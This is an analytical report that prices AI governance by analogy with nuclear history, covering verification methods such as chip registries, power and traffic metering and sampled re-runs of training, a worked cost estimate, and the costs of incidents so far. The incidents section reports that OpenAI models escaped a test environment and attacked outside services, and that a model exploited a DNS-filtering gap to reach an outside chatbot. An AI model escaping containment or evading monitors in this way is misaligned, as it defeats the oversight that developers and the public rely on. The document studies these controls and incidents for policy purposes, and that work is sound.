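Hatz found the 43 works in her review by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language writing that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She then checked the reference lists of the works she had chosen for more. The works cover four problems: early attempts to control a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Those on domestic regulation are the most optimistic, because they can draw on rules that already work in nuclear power and aviation. Most of the works on an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits.

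Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in any depth, and works that made no recommendations for AI. A short article arguing that the comparison is useless would probably have been excluded for both reasons. She cites several such critics, but most of the 43 works come from people who already thought nuclear history was worth studying, so the number of works is not evidence that the comparison is sound.

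Hatz's main conclusion is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Researchers can adapt nuclear concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and Ord takes this as a warning that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it at the end. Because governments once seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, researchers can propose something similar for AI without sounding absurd. Hatz adds that researchers also learn something useful when they find out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

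An estimator can use the nuclear record as a list of costs to look for in AI, but not to put dollar figures on them, because the two technologies are very different. For example, the present value of the cost of IAEA safeguards is about 3 percent of that of DOE's cleanup, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for AI.

### Five nuclear costs and their AI counterparts

FASAB's tests for federal liabilities are a convenient way to sort the AI counterparts, although they bind only the US government. Applied strictly, they require the event causing the cost to have already happened, which would exclude most AI costs. In the table, "probable" means only that someone will more likely than not have to pay, and "estimable" means that an analyst could base a figure on a study or similar experience. Proliferation control has two rows because the answers differ for chips and model weights.

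| Nuclear cost | Closest AI counterpart | Probable? | Estimable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Repairing insecure software and systems | Yes | One case at a time, not in total |
| Compensation | Paying people whom AI has harmed | Yes | Not until the law says who qualifies |
| Verification | Inspecting compute | Not without an agreement | Yes |
| Proliferation control: exports | Controlling advanced chips | Yes | Yes, except for lost sales |
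| Proliferation control: recovery | Getting back stolen or published weights | No | No |
| Remaining risk of catastrophe | The same | Not established | No |

For AI, the counterpart of nuclear cleanup is repair. A flawed model can leave security holes in the products that other companies build on it. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can fix the flaw for everyone at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that if the weights are public, the developer can't be sure that anyone will install the fix. The total cost therefore depends on how many flawed copies are in use, and nobody has a list of them, whereas DOE has a list of the places that might leak. FASAB also expects agencies to look for contamination they don't know about, by checking old aerial photographs, property records and complaints of unusual illness, and then to estimate unstudied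 sites from similar ones. Security researchers could do the same for software, but they would have to count the systems first. The cost of repair is easier to handle than that of nuclear waste in one way, because most software is replaced or abandoned within a couple of decades and the discount rate therefore matters much less.

Compensation is harder to predict, because courts and legislatures decide how large it is. AI has no counterpart to the nuclear programs' lists of covered diseases and places, so a person who loses money to a scam would have to show that a particular model was involved and that its developer was at fault. Hatz's review includes work by Trout on whether nuclear liability law could be adapted to AI. That law usually makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident regardless of who caused it, requires insurance, and caps the operator's total liability. The cap makes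 the operator's maximum cost easy to estimate, but victims or taxpayers bear any damage above it.

Unlike the cost of repair, the cost of inspecting compute is fairly easy to estimate but may never arise. Engineers can price seals, meters and inspectors, but no AI treaty obliges anyone to pay for them. 21 governments have asked for a "possible" oversight body, but that doesn't make one more likely than not. As with safeguards, inspection would mostly be a cost of governing AI rather than of having governed it too late.

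The United States imposed export controls on advanced AI chips sold to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, so the government can look up what it has spent on enforcement. The larger cost is probably the sales that American companies lose, and estimating those requires an assumption about what Chinese customers would have bought. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also cites a model in which overly strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry.

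*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks from published weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", and the models' safeguards as fairly easy to remove. Nobody knows how to recover weights once they have spread, so recovery is neither probable nor estimable, and FASAB's rules leave only the costs of study and containment. For a leaked model, containment would mean watching for misuse and strengthening whatever the model could be used to attack.

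The remaining risk of catastrophe also counts as neither. An AI disaster has no agreed probability and no past case from which to measure the damage, and the same is largely true of nuclear war.

### Copies, owners and speed

The cheap removal of Kazakhstan's uranium in 1994 has no AI equivalent, because a thief who sells stolen weights back can keep a copy. Money that would have been spent on recovering nuclear material therefore has to be spent on securing weights before a theft. Ansari notes that the size of the largest models gives defenders a small advantage, because unauthorized copying of terabytes may be easier to notice than the theft of a smaller file.

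Leaked weights lose some of their importance as better models appear, while plutonium stays usable in a bomb for thousands of years. But a model that can help somebody make a pathogen can still do so after a newer one comes out, so whether the danger fades depends mainly on whether defenses improve.

Ownership affects who pays. The US government owned Hanford, so taxpayers owe the cleanup and GAO can audit it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If one of their systems caused damage, the federal accounts would not include the cost until Congress agreed to pay for some of it. A large AI legacy cost could therefore build up outside any public total.

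Private ownership could also keep the cost down. Unlike the officers who ordered warheads, a company that expects to be sued has a reason to be careful. But this works only for damage the company can pay for. It can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to guard more carefully against an accident a hundred times as damaging as one that would bankrupt it.

Federal accounting rules partly address the problem of costs that arrive late. Under FASAB's rules, an agency running an ordinary plant must record a share of the expected cleanup cost as a liability each year the plant operates. If the plant will last 20 years and cost $20 billion to clean up, the agency records $1 billion a year from the start. AI developers have no comparable rule, and one would be hard to write without a list of the repairs they will owe.

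AI hardware is replaced much faster than anything at Hanford. By January 2026, Nvidia earned most of its AI revenue from the B300 chip and less than a tenth from the H100, its leading product a few years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. These figures cover only new sales, and many older chips are still running. Even so, a bad design decision in a chip won't still cause problems 80 years later, as the choice of carbon steel for Hanford's tanks does. But because chips are replaced so quickly, regulators who want security features in them have to get those features into every new generation. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

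By then any rule written today might be out of date. The compute used to train the largest models has doubled roughly every six months, according to research that Ansari cites. If that continued for the four years in which the chips were spreading, the largest training runs would grow 256-fold, and a treaty limit set at the start would cover many ordinary models by the end. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed limit would miss some dangerous models. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

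Violations could also happen faster in AI. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage considers it plausible that some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or even seconds. An inspectorate that has to notice a change within hours needs permanent monitoring, which is a different expense from a visit every three months.

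### Hardware that inspectors can count

The analogy holds best for hardware. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive, countable and made by very few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Brundage thinks the supply chain for compute is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. This compares companies that make chips with countries that own bombs. A fairer comparison is with the countries that can enrich uranium, and since there are about a dozen of them, chip production is still more concentrated.

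Ansari agrees that the similarities are real but points out that chips aren't radioactive, so a radiation detector at a border won't find them. The concentration of supply in a few companies may not last. In his pessimistic scenario it erodes by about 2032, and in his optimistic one by about 2036, as China builds its own chip industry and developers learn to train models across many scattered sites. Brundage expects inspectors to be able to follow the ten largest data centers but not the largest thousand.

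Counting chips also reveals little about how they are used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI lacks even the imperfect line between peaceful and military use that nuclear technology has. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the nuclear line is a hard one, because a country can run reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, but France does separate plutonium to make reactor fuel.

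The strongest critics reject the comparison. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that nobody can get elsewhere. They think AI has no such input, and cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China as evidence. They also argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

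Smuggling is weaker evidence than it looks, because export controls can make large projects slower and more expensive even when some goods get through, as some did under nuclear export controls. The point about gradual value is harder to answer. The IAEA knows roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, so it knows how much missing plutonium it can tolerate. Nobody can give a corresponding number of chips, so an estimator can't say how thorough inspections need to be or what they should cost.

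### Krawec's assessment of IAEA tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the IAEA's tools individually, whereas most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" treat the agency as a single thing to copy or reject. She lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country and looks for a counterpart to each in model development and compute. For each tool, she asks how complex it would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and whether it could be ready within a year. She discusses three of the tools in detail.

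| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Tagged collection of news, papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Developers publish more about incidents, audits and compute | Medium |
| Itemized list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data center | Low |

The database rates highest because independent researchers could build one for AI from public sources without anyone's agreement. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking them. Voluntary reporting comes next because the leading developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, though they could choose to stop. The hardware list would be simple to make, but it rates low because it needs a central body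 that can compel companies to report.

The most feasible tools provide the weakest evidence. Press releases won't reveal a data center that a country wants to hide. The IAEA's accounting depends on the itemized list. Krawec proposes overlapping several kinds of information, as the IAEA does, so that a false statement in one is likely to conflict with another. That seems right, but it works much better when one kind of information is compulsory. The ratings are also one researcher's judgment, and Krawec doesn't estimate what any of the tools would cost. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms in a similar way, finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed, and explicitly leaves out their economic costs.

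Krawec's results support the critics more than she suggests. The critics doubt that governments will create an international body with real powers, and the tool that rates low in her table is the one that needs such a body. Even if governments created one, enforcement would be a separate problem. Wasil (2024) makes this point about the IAEA in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, and Brundage, who supports an AI agency, draws the same lesson from Iran.

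An AI agreement might not need an international inspection agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Under the missile treaty of 1987, for example, thirty Americans lived next to a Soviet factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Treaties among many countries used inspectors from an institution about half the time. These were weapons treaties, and the pattern may not hold for software, but it suggests that an AI agreement between only the United States and China would probably rely on their own inspectors. In that case, the IAEA's budget would be the wrong starting point for estimating the cost of verification.

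The IAEA's budget would need adjusting even for a true AI agency, because most of it goes to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at the leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that had to match even the bottom of the engineers' range would pay each person about four times what the best-paid inspectors earn.

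### Tests for an AI cost figure

GAO's *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate* sets the standard that cost estimates for federal programs should be comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible. GAO's guide doesn't cover economic analyses, which compare one policy with another, so a claim about what early governance of AI would save also needs a test of the comparison. Adapted to AI, these tests become five questions.

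1. What does the figure include? "The cost of AI misuse" could mean repairs, compensation, lost output or all of them, for one country or the world. An estimate that counts a company's repair bill and also the insurance payment that covered it has counted the same money twice.
2. Compared with what? The damage from AI-written scams is smaller if people would have fallen for ordinary ones instead. A figure should say whether the alternative is no AI, the same AI a year later, or the same AI with better security.
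3. Where do the inputs come from? Somebody outside the organization should be able to trace each one to its source and repeat the calculation. KPMG couldn't do this for parts of DOE's liability.
4. How wide is the range? The estimator should vary the main assumptions and show which of them matter. Britain's nuclear cleanup authority has published a range, while DOE gives a single figure.
5. How have similar estimates turned out?

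AI is too new to have much of a record on the last question, and experience alone doesn't guarantee a good one. DOE had been building nuclear facilities for decades when GAO's *Assessing the Thoroughness of an Organization's Estimating Guidance* found that DOE's weapons agency was unlikely to produce reliable cost estimates, because neither the agency nor DOE required most of the practices needed to do so.

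Until AI programs have their own cost record, estimators can use the size of past errors in other programs' estimates. Most of the cleanup projects DOE finished between GAO's two audits cost less than estimated, but destroying the Army's chemical weapons cost about twenty times the original estimate. The chemical weapons program is probably the closest match for a new AI inspectorate or a large repair program, since the Army was also attempting something nobody had done on that scale. A range that stops at double the central figure is therefore probably too narrow for an early AI estimate.

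## Engineering estimates of what AI verification would cost

AI has no inspectorate yet, so there are no spending records to draw on. An estimate has to start from the parts of a verification system and work out what people, equipment and research each would need. Engineers have described most of these parts in detail but have priced only a few.

Most of the methods contribute to what Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting. It resembles the balance that nuclear inspectors draw up for plutonium. A data center with a known number of chips can do only so much work in a month, so inspectors subtract the work they have checked and look at what remains:

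unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − chip-hours of checked work

A data center with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 98 percent of them, 1.44 million are unaccounted for. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which comes to about 21 million chip-hours over 54 days. The unaccounted chip-hours would be about 7 percent of a training run that size.

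### Counting the chips

The cheapest part of verification is a registry of who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Owners would report their chips to a central body and update the entry whenever they sold or moved one. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in under a year. Much of the information already exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has no power to demand records, but it traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 percent to particular buildings, though it looked only for large buildings.

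Somebody then has to check the entries. In one method, several servers each send a coded challenge to a chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near that server. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method works only if each chip's secret key stays secret, which may require newer chips.

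Inspectors could also visit data centers to count the chips, compare their identifiers with the registry, check them for tampering and install cameras to monitor the racks between visits. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's study, governments could start this almost immediately. The cost depends mostly on the number of sites, because a small data center needs nearly as many inspectors as a large one.

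*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also includes methods that need hardly any equipment, such as interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers. These are cheap and have precedents, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country where speaking up is dangerous.

### Metering power and network traffic

Electricity use is a first clue to what the chips are doing. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. If an owner has declared 100,000 chips and the meter reads 150 megawatts, the owner has to explain the extra 20 megawatts, which could power about 15,000 more chips.

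Data centers already meter their power, so the extra cost is mainly for analysis and for instruments that both sides trust. Ansari reports that software using power, network and chip-activity data identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperated. But climate models and other scientific programs also draw a lot of power for long periods, and Ansari found no published figure for how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Each false alarm could mean an extra inspection, so the running costs are hard to estimate without that figure.

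Network traffic is more informative. When a developer trains a large model, groups of chips process different data and then share their results. Scher and Thiergart estimate this traffic for the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a full set of updates is about 810 gigabytes. A group of 128 chips would have to send one every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second. The same group answering questions in text would need to send only about 85 kilobytes a second, 1.5 million times less. A meter could therefore distinguish training from answering questions by measuring the amount of data, without reading it.

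Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the traffic between groups to 1 megabit a second, which would greatly slow even training methods that communicate 10,000 times less. They expect the equipment to be cheap because it would need only small changes to existing network hardware. But the limit would also hinder ordinary work. Loading the model onto the chips would take about 75 days at that speed, so inspectors would have to allow occasional full-speed transfers. Operators might also have to stop generating images and video.

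*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a different device, which would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world and compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of everything that passes. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors would get only the fingerprints, which don't reveal it. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and have the matching data checked. Splitters in the optical fiber would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so the two governments wouldn't need to agree on a processor they both trust. Reaching that agreement could be slow and expensive.

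### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors can check a training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer records the data and settings and saves the model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors load one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result matches the next saved copy.

Sampling keeps verification affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of an operator's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. The formula, which nuclear inspectors also use for containers, does not depend on the size of the data center. But a violation of a given size makes up a smaller fraction of the records at a larger data center, so inspectors need more checks to find it. An agreement that tolerates only small violations will therefore cost more to verify.

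The records contain the model's weights and the developer's methods, which no company or government wants to show a rival. Many proposals therefore include a mutually trusted data center, where both sides can run the checks and be confident that only the result gets out. It would need strong physical security, vetted chips and perhaps staff who live on site with little outside contact. Scher and Thiergart think it would take one to six years to set up. Different chips round arithmetic slightly differently, so exact checks are easiest on the same kind of chip that did the original work. The data center might therefore need some chips of every major type.

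### Published prices

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware. For example, if several countries pooled money and chips for a joint project, they could already check one another's contributions. Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One method would require special monitoring hardware in data centers and a mutually trusted data center, which they describe as major investments. They expect early research to reduce the cost.

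Scher and Thiergart discuss the cost of implementing several verification methods, mostly without giving figures. They think mass-producing sensors for chips could be "somewhat expensive" and take months to years. Their clearest figure is for software that screens a model's inputs and outputs for banned content, which they expect to add less than 10 percent to the cost of running the model.

In its 2026 proposals for managing automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates the cost of the hardware that researchers need at hundreds of thousands of dollars for an advanced AI server, over $3 million for a full rack and perhaps tens of millions for an ideal prototyping cluster. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives a similar price of $3.0 million for a rack with 72 chips. Racks make up 67 percent of the cost of building a data center,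 so the full cost is about $4.5 million per rack.

Specialists may be harder to get than racks. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes a small group of engineers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that many methods each need some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. A method that needed close to 200 experts for a year would occupy a field of 50 for about four years.

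Some components of AI verification look cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and expect the parts to cost less than the labor. Five engineers for four months, at $500,000 a year each, would cost about $830,000.

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models, and that OpenAI paid for them. The $400,000 covers one incident at one company and excludes the investigators' pay.

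### A worked estimate for 50 data centers

These figures are enough to roughly estimate the cost of a small verification system. Suppose several governments agree to limit large training runs and to monitor the 50 largest data centers for five years. Scher and Thiergart give 50 as an example of how few sites might need monitoring if things go well.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 50 | Sourced (Scher and Thiergart) |
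| Chips at each | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Inspectors at each | 10 | Assumed |
| Cost of an inspector | $250,000 a year | Assumed |
| Sensors for each rack | $10,000 | Assumed |
| Cameras, network devices and installation | $6 million a site | Assumed |
| Trusted data center | 20 racks at $4.5 million | Price sourced (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*), size assumed |
| Research | 200 experts for a year on each of two methods | Sourced (Scher and Thiergart), as an upper figure |
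| Cost of an expert | $500,000 a year | Assumed |
| Prototyping cluster | $50 million | Assumed, within a sourced range (IFP) |
| Location checks | $1 million | Sourced (Ansari) |
| Registry staff | 20, at $250,000 a year | Assumed |

Ten inspectors are about enough to keep two on duty at all hours. The $250,000 per inspector covers pay, travel and offices, and is nearly twice the top salary that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for inspectors. The $500,000 per expert is the bottom of their range for senior engineers at the leading AI companies. The two research projects cover re-running and the trusted data center. Scher and Thiergart rate both as needing innovation.

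At 72 chips to a rack, each site has about 1,400 racks. Their sensors would cost $14 million, and the other equipment would bring the total to $20 million a site. Running the trusted data center would cost roughly another $2.4 million a year. This assumes that its 20 racks use about 2.4 megawatts and that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $1 billion a year to run, as *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates.

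| Part of the system | Five-year cost (millions) | Yearly average (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring hardware at the sites | $1,000 | $200 | 50% |
| Inspectors | $625 | $125 | 31% |
| Research and prototyping | $250 | $50 | 13% |
| Trusted data center | $100 | $20 | 5% |
| Registry and location checks | $25 | $5 | 1% |
| **Total** | **$2,000** | **$400** | **100%** |

The total is about twice what the IAEA spends on safeguards in a year. Five years of verification would add only about 0.6 percent to the cost of building the data centers, which would be about $310 billion at $4.5 million a rack.

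Monitoring hardware is the largest item, and its price is an assumption. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Yearly total |
|---|---|
| Sensors cost $1,000 a rack | $275 million |
| Sensors cost $100,000 a rack | $1.65 billion |
| 30 inspectors at each site | $650 million |
| Inspectors cost $1 million a year each | $775 million |
| Inspectors re-run 1 percent of all the work | $1.1 billion |
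| 500 sites | $2.2 billion |

Thirty American inspectors lived next to the Soviet missile factory under the 1987 treaty. For AI, inspectors might cost $1 million each if the job needed people whom AI companies also want to hire. In the central estimate, the trusted data center has 1,440 chips, enough to re-run about 0.03 percent of the work on the 5 million monitored chips. Re-running 1 percent would take 50,000 chips.

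The number of sites affects the cost most. Scher and Thiergart think governments will probably have to monitor many more than 50, especially as developers learn to train models with less compute. They cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, not all of them for AI. Their 500-site estimate assumes that each additional site has 10,000 chips and needs the same ten inspectors and $6 million of fixed equipment. Inspectors then account for more than half of the total cost, because there are ten times as many sites but not quite twice as many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect enforcement to get more expensive as violations require less compute, because more organizations will be capable of them.

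A twentyfold overrun, like the one in the Army's chemical weapons program, would raise the central estimate to $8 billion a year, more than any of these variations. Getting an actual quote for rack sensors would improve the estimate far more than getting a better price for the registry.

### Building verification in or adding it later

Builders of a new data center can leave room for sensors and arrange the cables so that traffic passes through a few points. They can also order chips with security features. In a design Ansari describes, 10,000 small blocks on each chip would check that the chip has permission to run. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. If that raised the price of a rack by 0.5 percent, the increase would be $15,000, which is close to the $10,000 that the worked estimate assumes for add-on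 sensors. The equipment alone may therefore cost about the same whether it is built into the chips or added on.

Shutting down the computers to install the monitoring hardware could cost more than the hardware itself. A site with 1,400 racks costs about $6.2 billion. If the owner writes that off evenly over five years, each idle day costs about $3.4 million, and six idle days would cost as much as the site's monitoring hardware. An owner could avoid most of this cost by installing the hardware a few racks at a time, or while replacing old chips.

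Some chips may be expensive to upgrade. Baker and colleagues think operators could add some kinds of network taps and power sensors to existing chips, but the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Verification that relies on a chip's own security features might require replacing insecure chips. New racks for one site would cost about $4.2 billion, roughly 200 times the price of the monitoring hardware. The additional cost would be lower if the chips were near the end of their useful life.

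Add-on equipment could also be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure that fit existing chips or servers would take one to three years, and secure new chips two to five. Governments in a hurry would therefore probably have to pay for add-on equipment, even if building security features into new chips is cheaper in the long run.

None of these studies measures the difference in cost between building verification into a data center and adding it later. IFP proposes a pilot data center with verification built in, partly to show that it can work at a reasonable cost. If the builders published the extra cost, then fitted the same equipment to an ordinary data center and published that cost too, other researchers could use the measured difference instead of guessing.

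### Costs missing from the estimates

No independent body has priced a complete verification system. The existing figures come mostly from people who want governments to build one. Cankaya and colleagues are estimating the cost of their own design, and IFP is asking for funding. Scher and Thiergart wrote their study at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. They say, though, that they have low confidence in most of their feasibility ratings, which assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

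Prototypes exist for some parts. Nvidia sells chips that can prove to an outsider what software they are running, although Ansari notes that this does not yet work across the many chips needed for a large training run. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their device in software but have not built it. According to IFP, most of the promising technologies have not reached the prototype stage. Nobody has run all the parts together in a working data center, and fixing problems that arise when they are combined could be expensive.

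The estimates also tend to leave out the cost of lost secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever controls the system. Scher and Thiergart call it extremely costly to let foreign inspectors read a developer's code, even temporarily, but they don't estimate the cost. If a leak would cost a developer $10 billion and inspections added a 1 percent chance of one each year, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. For four such developers, it would be $400 million a year, which equals the whole budget in the worked estimate.

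Restrictions on how people use AI could cost even more. The worked estimate leaves out the software that screens a model's inputs and outputs, because a limit on training runs doesn't require it. If an agreement also restricted use, and screening took up 10 percent of the computing at the 50 sites, it would use about $6 billion worth of data-center capacity a year, 15 times the cost of the inspection system. The true figure would be lower, because 10 percent is Scher and Thiergart's upper limit and developers already run similar software to catch misuse.

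Without working verification tools, governments might have to rely on much cruder restrictions. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data-center shutdowns. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) agrees that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down, and adds that verification tools would let them restart. Keeping the 50 data centers in the worked estimate idle would waste about $170 million a day, not counting the work they would have done. In less than three days, the loss would exceed the estimated cost of monitoring them for a year.

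## Recorded costs of AI harms and repairs so far

By late 2026, AI companies had begun paying for things that had already gone wrong, so some of these costs no longer have to be estimated. But of five well-known cases, only one has a published cost.

| Case | Published cost |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement over pirated books | $1.5 billion |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI | None yet |
| OpenAI's training pause, September 20 to October 1, 2026 | None |
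| Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in its internal evaluations | None |
| An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal | None |

### Settlements and lawsuits

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, downloaded books from two pirate libraries, and the books' copyright owners sued. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the company will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each. By April 2026, owners had filed claims for 91 percent of the works. Lawyers will receive $101.6 million, about a third of what they first requested, and expenses and administration will cost about $21 million more.

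Most of the settlement is a transfer from Anthropic to authors, whereas DOE's spending at Hanford uses up labor and materials that could have been used elsewhere. The resources the settlement uses up are closer to the roughly $120 million that goes to lawyers and administrators. The settlement also doesn't measure the harm, because the law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, and the same downloads could have cost Anthropic anywhere from $96 million to $72 billion.

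Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals in the case, and the last settlement installment is due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. The owners gave up claims about past copying, but they can still sue over what Claude writes or over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward.

This case allows an unusually direct comparison between acting early and paying later, because Anthropic pirated books and later bought and scanned printed ones. A judge ruled the buying and scanning lawful in June 2025. The pirated collection held more than seven million copies. At an assumed $20 per book, buying and scanning seven million would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. The real saving might have been smaller, since some books are hard to find and scanning takes time, which a company in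 a race may value highly. It might also have been larger, since many of the copies were probably duplicates that Anthropic wouldn't have needed to buy.

The suits against OpenAI have no such figure. Florida sued in June 2026, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits. The maximum penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. It would be $1 billion if the court counted 100,000 affected users separately, but $100,000 if it counted ten misleading statements.

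More claims may follow. A coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI that same month (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Eight states sued the company in October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. Until courts decide, an accountant could describe these suits in a note to the financial statements but would have little basis for estimating their cost.

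### Training pauses and security work

OpenAI has paused training twice. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" but does not give a figure.

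OpenAI's system for monitoring its models uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Scher and Thiergart had expected software that screens a model's inputs and outputs to add less than 10 percent. OpenAI's system does a harder job, since it also inspects the model's internal activity and investigates suspicious behavior, but the comparison suggests that estimates made before anyone has built a system can be too low.

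The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a model in a closed test environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the company decided not to restart the affected training run, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Training resumed after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

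In the worked estimate for AI verification, an idle day at a site with 100,000 chips wastes about $3.4 million, so 11 days would waste roughly $37 million. That is probably too high for the chips, because OpenAI could have used many of them for other work while ChatGPT kept running. But it leaves out the abandoned training run and any sales lost to the delay, either of which might be larger.

Only the extra expense of building secure test environments in a hurry, with research stopped, counts as a cost of acting late. OpenAI would have needed the environments anyway, and building them earlier would also have cost money. OpenAI hasn't separated that extra expense from the rest, and it may not be able to.

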